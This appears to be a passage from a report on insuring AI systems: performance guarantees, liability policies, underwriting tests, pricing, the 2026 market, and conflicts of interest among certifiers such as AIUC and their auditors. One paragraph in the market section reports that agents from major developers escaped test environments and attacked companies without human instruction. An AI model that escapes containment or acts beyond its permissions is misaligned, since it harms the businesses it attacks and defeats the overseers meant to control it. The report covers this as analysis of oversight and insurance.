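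Chance is unlikely to explain the jump to 6%, because a model with a true error rate of 4% would make 60 or fewer errors in 2,000 test cases only about 1% of the time. It is much more likely that the test cases differed from the customer's invoices or that something changed after the test. Chance would matter more in a smaller test. With 200 cases and the same 3% error rate, the confidence interval would run from about 0.6% to 5.4%, so the model's true error rate might have been above the 4% threshold from the start.

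The premium depends on how likely such a change is. If the insurer estimates a 5% chance of a year like this one, its expected payout is $5,000, but at 15% it is $15,000. The insurer cannot use the 2,000 test cases to determine which estimate is right, because they all come from before the change.

### Guarantees and liability cover

Munich Re's *Insuring Generative AI* describes three kinds of aiSure cover. The first backs a vendor's guarantee, as in the example. The second pays a company for its own losses when a model it uses underperforms, as when a car maker's inspection system starts to miss defects. The third covers lawsuits, such as a claim that a university's admissions model discriminated against a protected group.

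The trigger for a payout can be a comparison with human performance instead of a simple percentage. Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* describes a bank that replaces its property valuers with a model. The insurer pays when the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. Someone then has to decide what a human valuer would have done, which is harder than counting errors.

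Liability cover pays for harm to other people and usually for the cost of defending a claim. In one scenario from Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance*, a retailer's chatbot quotes a refund policy the retailer does not have, and customers bring a class action for the refunds. The insurance pays the settlement and agreed legal costs, above the deductible and up to the coverage limit.

A performance guarantee and a liability policy can give opposite results. If one misread invoice costs the customer $2 million but the overall error rate stays at 3%, the guarantee pays nothing, while a liability policy might pay if the customer sues. If thousands of errors cost $50 each, a guarantee can pay for losses too small to be worth a lawsuit. Munich Re's *aiSure* describes the insurance as suited to frequent, small losses that add up. The insurance is a poor fit for a rare disaster, which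 may hardly change the overall error rate.

Some policies combine the two. Insurance Journal reports that Armilla and Chaucer built their 2025 liability policy on an earlier warranty-style product. According to *Insurers launch cover for losses caused by AI chatbot errors*, a news report that Armilla reproduces, a single mistake would not trigger a payment under the policy, but a fall in a chatbot's accuracy from 95% to 85% could. Armilla has since widened the policy, but one of its current scenarios still depends on an AI agent, a system that acts on a user's behalf, falling below an accuracy measure written into the policy. A customer therefore needs to know whether a valid legal claim is enough for a payment or whether the model must also have missed a target.

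### What the insurer has to check

The test cases have to resemble the work the model will do. Suppose 90% of the test invoices were clean printed ones, on which the model erred 2% of the time, and 10% were handwritten, on which it erred 12% of the time, giving the overall error rate of 3%. If 40% of the customer's invoices are handwritten, the overall rate doubles to 6%, even though the model's error rate on each kind is the same as in the test. An insurer that saw only the overall error rate from the test would miss this risk.

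*Insuring AI*, a presentation by the Munich Re underwriter Prosiegel, calls a change in the mix of inputs covariate shift and distinguishes it from concept drift, in which the right answer for a given input changes. A house that sold for $400,000 last year may fetch $350,000 now, so a valuation model trained on last year's sales would overvalue it even though the house has not changed. Munich Re's underwriters look at stress test results and at how a model's performance has varied over time and across subsets of the data. Those checks could reveal the problem with handwriting, but they can't reveal a future fall in house prices.

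Generative AI, which produces text or images, is harder to test because a question can have many acceptable answers. Munich Re's paper on insuring it recommends evaluating the AI on a single task, limiting the topics and format of users' queries, and clearly defining what counts as a false answer. The test should cover all permitted inputs, or at least a representative sample. This works better for a chatbot that answers questions about one company's refunds than for an assistant that people can ask to do anything.

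Updates can make the evaluation out of date. Many vendors build their products on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company runs and may change without much notice. Munich Re requires these vendors to monitor their products more closely. It also says that if the foundation model gets worse, an insurer can pause the guarantee, change the threshold or change the price.

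A pause could remove the cover just when the customer needs it. In the invoice example, the model might make errors on 3% of the first 50,000 invoices and, after an update, on 9% of the rest. The average error rate is 6%, so the policy pays $100,000. But if the insurer detects the problem halfway through and pauses the guarantee, only the first 50,000 invoices count, and the insurer pays nothing. If the contract required the insurer or the vendor to warn the customer, the customer could at least stop using the model.

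The parties can also distort the measure, sometimes without breaking any rule. A vendor that guarantees it will catch 99% of fraud can meet that target by flagging every payment. If 1,000 of 100,000 payments were fraudulent, it would catch them all but also block 99,000 honest ones, so the contract also needs a limit on false alarms. It also matters who decides what counts as an error, because the vendor gains from a low count and the customer gains from a high one once the rate has passed the threshold. An insurer can reduce this problem by using outcomes that neither party controls, such as a house's sale price.

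A loan model's errors can be hard to measure. MKIII sells a model that predicts which borrowers will default, and both Munich Re and Armilla have announced insurance for its performance. According to Insurance Business' *AI makes mistakes?*, the cover pays when defaults exceed the model's predictions because of "excess errors" by the model. If the model predicted 3% and 5% of borrowers defaulted during a recession, someone would have to decide how much of the difference was due to the model and how much to the economy. Munich Re's aiSure page lists shifts in borrower behaviour among the covered causes, so the two may be hard to separate. A lender also never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so it can't identify every mistake from its records.

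Insurance Business also reports that the cover has helped lenders reduce the capital they must hold against their loans, and it quotes a source calling this relief "the main value". European banks bought most of AIG's swaps for a similar reason. A lender that wants the capital relief may care less about how strict the insurer's threshold is.

### Methods, prices and claims

Munich Re has published more about its statistical methods than about its results. Its FAQ refers readers to two papers on estimating how likely a model is to be wrong. *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (2024) covers models that sort cases into categories. It compares ways of calibrating a model's stated confidence, so that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, and proposes a method based on conformal prediction.

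Conformal prediction normally starts with a desired level of confidence and uses past errors to find a range of answers wide enough to achieve it. The researchers instead start with the range that matters and work out how much confidence to place in it. If a house is valued at $400,000 and the valuation is guaranteed to within 10%, the range is $360,000 to $440,000. If 950 of 1,000 comparable past valuations were within 10% of the sale price, the estimated risk of a miss is roughly 5%.

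*Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (2023) applies conformal prediction to models that predict numbers. "Distribution-free" means the method does not assume that errors follow a particular pattern, such as a bell curve. Standard versions of conformal prediction still assume that future cases resemble past ones. Munich Re's *Generating content with AI* lists later research on language-model methods that remain valid when the data change.

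Less is public about individual models. Armilla (2025) announced that it had evaluated MKIII's loan model for performance, fairness and robustness, and that the warranty would pay if accuracy fell below verified thresholds. Neither that announcement nor Munich Re's *Case Study* of MKIII gives a threshold or a price. Armilla's *Accend's Business Risk Evaluation System* (2024) summarizes its evaluation of a tool for checking business customers. It reports "high accuracy" and a pass in every area but gives no figures. Customers may see the details in their contracts, but outsiders cannot tell how demanding the tests were.

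One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024), a broker's outline of Armilla's warranty, has the clearest public information about prices. The premium was 3% to 5% of the customer's subscription to the model, and the maximum payment was the model's annual cost. The assessment cost another $10,000 to $20,000, however many customers bought a warranty on the same model. For a $100,000 annual subscription, the premium would have been $3,000 to $5,000, and the warranty would have paid at most $100,000, even if the model's errors cost the customer $1 million.

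The sample terms also excluded cyberattacks, vendor changes that altered the model's performance, and uses that differed from those in Armilla's report. They also excluded data that were inaccurate or incomplete compared with the data Armilla had tested. An insurer needs some exclusion of this kind because it can't predict how a model will perform on data it wasn't tested on. But an insurer that interpreted the wording broadly could refuse to pay for some of the most common causes of error. Newer policies may be more generous than these terms from June 2024. Armilla (2026) lists drift among the causes of loss that its liability policy covers.

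Munich Re describes its pricing only in general terms, saying that premiums depend on the quality of the model and the stability of its performance. Armilla has told reporters that it does not need years of claims to price a policy. Thaler (2025) reports in *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* that its chief executive, Karthik Ramakrishnan, said the company can project the probability that a model will fail. That may be true for a well-tested model doing a narrow task. Checking it would require comparing Armilla's projections with the failures that followed, and the company appears not to have published such a comparison.

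Even less is public about refusals and claims. A Chaucer executive said that his company would not cover AI systems it considered too prone to breaking down. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that this kind of product already had claims experience, but the newspaper printed no figures. None of the three firms appears to publish the share of applicants it rejects, the number of claims it receives or the total it has paid. A low number of claims would be hard to interpret anyway, because it could result from good models, lenient thresholds or broad exclusions.

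### The market in late 2026

Ordinary insurance policies seldom excluded AI when Munich Re wrote its paper on generative AI, after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. So a general liability policy might pay if an AI-controlled machine injured somebody, even though the insurer had never considered that risk when it set the premium. Insurers call this silent cover. Trout and colleagues think most of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still silent in 2026. They cite one survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, and another in which only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

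Insurers have begun to remove the silent cover. According to the law firm Fenwick, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Each insurer decides whether to use them. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that courts have not yet settled how broadly such exclusions apply, so some customers may not know whether they are covered until after a loss.

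Specialist insurers are selling policies to fill the gap. In May 2026, reported limits on standalone AI liability policies ranged from $2 million to $50 million. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer but only $5 million per model, so a company that depends on one model cannot use the full $25 million for it.

Several of the newest products are for AI agents. In November 2026 Cowbell announced a liability policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use agents, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026) adds that the policy covers situations outside standard cyber and general liability policies. A month earlier, the San Francisco start-up Harbor had raised $10 million. Harbor wants to monitor all of a company's agents, block harmful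 actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Such a service would resemble early boiler insurance.

It is harder to define what triggers a payout when the guarantee covers an agent. An invoice is either right or wrong, but an agent that books travel may take fifty steps, recover from two mistakes and still choose a bad flight. A contract could count mistaken steps, failed bookings or money lost, and the same agent might meet the guarantee on one measure and miss it on another.

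*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the cyber insurers MSIG, QBE and Beazley were also reviewing their policy wording. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and attacked companies without direct human instruction, though no damage was reported. Traditional policies define a cyberattack with a human attacker in mind, so insurers have to decide whether an agent acting on its own fits that definition.

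One failure can also involve several policies. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM that sets out four scenarios: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a faulty output that harms a third party, and an outage at an important AI provider. The report concluded that each would involve different policies but did not specify which. In February 2026, Armilla and Chaucer introduced a partial solution, a package that combines cyber, technology and AI liability cover, with rules agreed in advance for dividing a loss among them.

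Limits remain low partly because many AI products could fail together. Trout and colleagues report that three foundation model providers account for more than 80% of deployments. An insurer might back 200 guarantees, each with a 2% chance of costing it $1 million in a year. It would expect to pay $4 million, and if the failures were independent it would very rarely pay more than $10 million. But if all 200 products used the same foundation model, one bad update could cost it $200 million.

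Trout and colleagues think policies for large companies could offer billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate on data, standards and research. For now, they recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures at foundation model providers. The exclusion would protect insurers from the kind of correlated losses that ruined mortgage guarantors, but it would leave those losses with the vendors and their customers.

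## Conflicts of interest among AI insurers and assessors

Some companies that sell AI insurance also test the products they insure. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which launched publicly in July 2025, also writes the standard it tests against. That standard, AIUC-1, has more than 50 controls for AI agents, meant to prevent failures such as data leaks and unauthorised actions. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser compares the arrangement to the issuer-pays model of credit ratings. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business would suffer if they certified bad agents. Whether they are right depends on who pays AIUC and who would pay the claims.

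### Who tests, who pays and who carries the loss

Cisco lists itself, the research organisation MITRE, the Cloud Security Alliance and a Stanford laboratory as technical contributors to AIUC's standard. Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, says in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) that certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the vendor's safeguards, helps the vendor close them, and then attacks the agent with simulated threats. An audit firm reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard, and AIUC issues the certificate.

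Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) says the auditor is also responsible for the testing. Mindgard sells AI testing and does not audit against the standard, so Schellman's account is probably better, and Zeltser agrees with Schellman.

AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, said in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a November 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, that developers pay a yearly fee for certification, and he confirmed that it runs from five to six figures. The certificate lasts a year and requires new technical tests every quarter. The developer also chooses its auditor from the firms AIUC has accredited, which include Coalfire, BDO and Grant Thornton, according to Sensiba, another accredited firm.

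It is harder to establish who would pay a claim. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reported that AIUC offered cover of up to $50 million, backed by unnamed insurers. The description of GRC Engineer's *AIUC-1* (2026), a March podcast with AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani, mentions insurance through Lloyd's of London. Mindgard describes AIUC as a managing general agent and names the insurer Beazley as one supplier of capital, but it relies on unspecified media reports, and neither AIUC nor Beazley appears to have confirmed this publicly. AIUC could hardly carry the largest policies alone, because a single claim at the $50 million limit would exceed the $40 million that Neely's *AIUC $40m* (2026) reports it has raised.

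Armilla's arrangement is better documented. Lloyd's' *Armilla AI* describes the company as a managing general agent and a coverholder, which can accept risks on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's. Armilla confirms on its website that certain Lloyd's underwriters back its liability policy. A group of reinsurers backs its separate performance guarantee, according to GARP (2025). Armilla's own staff assess the AI system. AgentInsured's *Armilla and the Lloyd's Coverholder Model* explains that a coverholder earns commission while the Lloyd's syndicate, the group that supplies the capital, bears the risk. This is how coverholders normally work, but Armilla's contracts are private and could give it a share of the losses.

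Munich Re is the closest of the three to a checker that bears losses. It evaluates the model, sets the premium, and promises to carry the risk of underperformance on its own balance sheet. Its position is less clear when it works with Mosaic, because the two companies have not announced how they split the losses.

### How much an agent loses when it is wrong

Nathan Labenz, an investor in AIUC's first funding round, asked Kvist in an interview how the company would avoid the fate of the rating agencies. Kvist answered that Moody's had nothing at stake except trust, while insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game". He pointed to Underwriters Laboratories as a success that insurers had created.

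The comparison gives AIUC only limited support. Fire insurers founded the Chicago laboratory and controlled its board for decades, so the companies that would pay for damage from a faulty socket had power over the people who tested it. At AIUC, the testing company controls the standard and the insurers supply capital. The insurers have some influence because they can refuse to renew that capital, but AIUC's own stake depends on terms it has not published. Mindgard thinks those terms may include a contingent commission, an extra payment that grows when claims are low.

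Suppose a certifier also sells insurance on commission. It charges a vendor $100,000 for a certificate and keeps 15% of a $400,000 premium, earning $160,000 in total. If the vendor's agent has a 10% chance of causing a $10 million loss, the insurer expects to pay $1 million in claims but receives only $340,000 after commission, so it would want the certifier to turn the vendor away. The certifier still gains by accepting the vendor unless the loss would cost it more than $1.6 million in future income, since a 10% chance of losing that amount offsets the $160,000 it earns.

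Losing its insurers could easily cost the certifier that much. If it has 50 such customers, it earns $3 million a year in commission, and losing its insurers for seven months would cost it more than $1.6 million. A contingent commission calculated on all 50 policies would add to the penalty. So the founders' argument is reasonable even if AIUC pays no claims itself. The argument fails if the insurers blame the losses on bad luck, or if the founders expect to sell the company before the losses arrive.

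Insurers can also limit the damage in advance, since a coverholder may accept only the risks allowed by its written agreement with the syndicate. But a syndicate often hires a specialist because it lacks the expertise to judge AI systems, and AgentInsured points out that Armilla acts as both underwriter and technical evaluator. The syndicate can count claims and cap policy sizes more easily than it can tell whether a test was too lenient.

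Assessment fees further complicate Armilla's incentives. At the prices in its 2024 sample terms, an assessment might cost $15,000 and one customer's premium $4,000. If Armilla kept the whole fee and a 15% commission on the premium, it would earn $600 in commission per customer and need 25 customers to match the fee. With only a few customers, such a business depends on fees from vendors who want to pass an assessment, much as a checker paid by fees does.

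### One company at several stages

AIUC helps vendors prepare for the tests that it then runs. Dattani told Labenz that AIUC's smallest customer had two or three employees when they began, and that AIUC worked closely with them to install safeguards and fix the problems that testing had found. A company that small probably gained a lot from the help. But the help also meant that AIUC was partly checking its own advice, and that a failing result would have disappointed a customer it had spent weeks preparing.

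AIUC relies on outside auditors to deal with conflicts of interest. One of them, Schellman, says it only assesses clients and doesn't sell them consulting or other services. Schellman audited UiPath, a software company that TechIntelPro reports had helped shape the standard as a founding technical contributor. It makes sense to consult companies that build agents because they know how agents fail, but they also know which requirements would be expensive to meet. An outside auditor can catch a company that breaks a rule, but can't detect from compliance alone whether the company successfully argued for an easier rule.

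The auditors' independence is also limited. They need AIUC's accreditation to do the work, rely on AIUC for the technical results, and need vendors to choose them. Zeltser warns that auditors compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already damaged the credibility of SOC 2, a widely used report on companies' security controls.

The AIUC-1 standard is public, so it is hard to weaken a requirement secretly. But the standard does not define "AI agent", and the vendor chooses which agent to submit and which tools and data it has. A vendor could certify a customer-service agent that only looks up orders, then sell a version that can also issue refunds. Zeltser advises buyers to check which version the audit covered. He also notes that a vendor can satisfy some of the controls on safety and harm to society with documents alone.

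Kvist acknowledged that testing has no clear stopping point. AIUC runs several rounds, and he said the market ultimately determines how much assurance customers want and will pay for. But an insurer facing a $50 million loss may want more testing than the vendor wants to buy. Mindgard also found no published procedure for fixing problems or withdrawing the certificate after a vendor fails a quarterly test.

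AIUC also has personal ties to Anthropic, one of the large AI developers. Reinsurance News reports that Kvist was Anthropic's first product and marketing hire, and Coverager lists Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann among AIUC's investors. These ties matter little when AIUC certifies a voice agent, but Dattani has said that the same approach could work for foundation models. AIUC would then have to judge Anthropic or its competitors.

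### Insurance as an advertisement

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, announced that its voice agents could now be insured "just like any other employee". The company says its technology powers more than three million agents. If its policy had the $50 million limit that AIUC advertised in 2025, the cover would come to less than $17 per agent. Most agents will never cause a claim, so this is not a sensible way to price the policy, but it shows how little customers can learn from the word "insured". A fault in the shared software could affect thousands of customers, who would all draw on the same limit.

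The advertising may even replace other checks. Vendors often have to let a prospective customer try their product for weeks, in a trial called a proof of concept (POC), before it will buy. Munich Re tells vendors that a guarantee can eliminate long trials, asking "why perform lengthy POCs when the outcome is insured?" But a trial uses the customer's own data, so it could reveal that a model trained on printed invoices struggles with handwritten ones. The insurance would pay for only some of those errors afterwards.

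Vendors help set that threshold, and they can advertise the cover whether the threshold is strict or lenient. The Decoder's *Lloyd's insurers launch first AI chatbot error policies* cites an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a nonexistent discount. Armilla said its policy would have applied if the chatbot had performed well below expectations. A vendor that sets low expectations pays a smaller premium and makes a claim less likely. Its customers can protect themselves by checking the threshold, which has to appear in the contract, but they may have seen only the advertisement when they chose the product.

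AIUC gives buyers more information than Armilla and Munich Re do. Kvist described a report that lists a vendor's safeguards and shows how the agent performed in the tests, so that a business can decide whether to use it. The other two firms have published only summaries of their assessments of individual models. Insurers have good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed list of weaknesses would help attackers and competitors, but outsiders then have to trust the insurer's judgment.

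Vendors can also compare insurers. AgentInsured (2026) reports that Testudo, another Lloyd's-backed firm, offers up to $9.25 million per customer, well below Armilla's limit. Suppose a model will cause average losses of $100,000 a year, and each insurer makes an honest estimate that is equally likely to be $80,000, $100,000 or $120,000. If each insurer charges what it expects to lose, a vendor that takes the lowest of three quotes will pay about $87,000 on average.

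The same arithmetic inflated credit ratings, but here the insurer that wins the customer loses about $13,000 a year. Insurers should learn to be more careful, provided the losses are frequent enough to notice. If the $100,000 average annual loss comes from a $2 million loss once in twenty years, an insurer could undercharge for a decade and see only profits, while a managing general agent would collect commission throughout.

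### When a certificate becomes compulsory

AIUC-1 is voluntary, but Kvist told Fortune (2025) that agents that pass could get better insurance terms, as cars with airbags do. Better terms would be a sound reason to value the certificate if insurers had found that certified agents cause fewer losses. A rule that required the certificate regardless of losses would give it a regulatory licence, and some of the people who favour such a rule have a stake in the result.

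In July 2026 Trout and colleagues compared existing AI standards in their report on insuring agents. They recommended that governments recognise effective private standards in regulatory guidance or purchasing rules, and that reinsurers encourage insurers to treat certain standards as a sign of lower risk, or possibly as a minimum requirement for cover. Trout works for AIUC, and Kvist and Dattani were coauthors, which the report discloses on its title page. Other authors came from competing insurers, universities and AI developers, and the report says that its authors do not necessarily agree with every claim. The second author, Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, is listed as a contributor to AIUC-1, so he has both expertise in the standard and an interest in it.

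Readers can use the disclosure to discount the recommendations, but the recommendations may still be right. Trout also disclosed his job in his earlier article on insurance, for which he received no money from AIUC. The proposal to recognise private standards would be safer if regulators accepted several standards and compared the later losses under each. If reinsurers required AIUC-1 and large customers required insurance, vendors would have to buy the certificate whether or not it predicted losses.

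An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The audits begin in 2028. An AIUC-1 certificate covers a particular agent, so it would not obviously satisfy a requirement to audit a developer. The law will still guarantee demand for auditors, and a developer that can choose its auditor has a reason to look for an undemanding one.

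In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy writer Dean Ball suggests that private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, should certify developers that volunteer. Developers that pass would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. This would bring outside scrutiny without a large new regulator, and developers would know more clearly what the law expected of them. Government could withdraw its authorisation from a careless certifier.

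Legal protection would make even an inaccurate certificate extremely valuable, and would weaken the insurer's reason to check. Suppose a developer faces $3 million a year in expected misuse claims, all of them insured, and a $1 million testing programme would halve them. The programme saves the insurer $1.5 million, so it is worth paying for. If certification blocks two-thirds of the claims, the same programme saves the insurer only $500,000, and the insurer will not pay for it. The misuse does as much harm as before, but the victims bear more of the cost. Under this proposal, government oversight of the certifiers would therefore have to provide much of the incentive for careful checking that fear of claims provides in the insurance model.

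### Rules for independent auditors

International standards already set impartiality rules for a related kind of audit. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI, and ISO/IEC 42006, which BSI announced in July 2025, governs the bodies that certify organisations against it. The *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), which India's accreditation board, NABCB, uses to examine these certifiers, makes each one responsible for its own impartiality. A certifier must not let commercial or financial pressure compromise its work, and its senior managers must adopt a conflict-of-interest policy.

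These rules still allow the applicant to choose and pay the certifier. Their main advantage over AIUC's system is that a separate accreditation board examines the certifier and can refuse to accredit it. AIUC accredits the auditors of its own standard, so nobody outside the company has formal power to tell it that an auditor, or its own testing, is too lenient. However, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers an organisation's management procedures, and an organisation with excellent procedures can still sell an agent that leaks data. Zeltser recommends asking vendors for both certificates.

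AVERI, a research institute that promotes independent audits of AI developers, is more concerned with what auditors can see. Its founder, Miles Brundage, and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outside auditors need deep and secure access to information that developers do not publish. They proposed four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that could withstand attempts at deception. Access is partly a matter of independence, since even an honest auditor cannot verify much if the developer selects what the auditor sees. Four AVERI researchers also coauthored the July 2026 insurance report, which calls for accreditation programmes for third-party auditors.

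Neither accreditation nor access determines who chooses the auditor. Schellman's refusal to consult removes one source of pressure, but a vendor unhappy with Schellman's findings could hire a different firm the next year. The Gujarat experiment went further by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a central pool and repeating some of their measurements. Repeat measurement suits AI testing better than it suited credit ratings, because a second laboratory can run the same attacks on the same version of an agent within days. AIUC could invite an outside laboratory to repeat a random sample of its tests and publish how often the results differed. Buyers would then have direct evidence of how lenient AIUC is long before there were enough insurance claims to judge it by.
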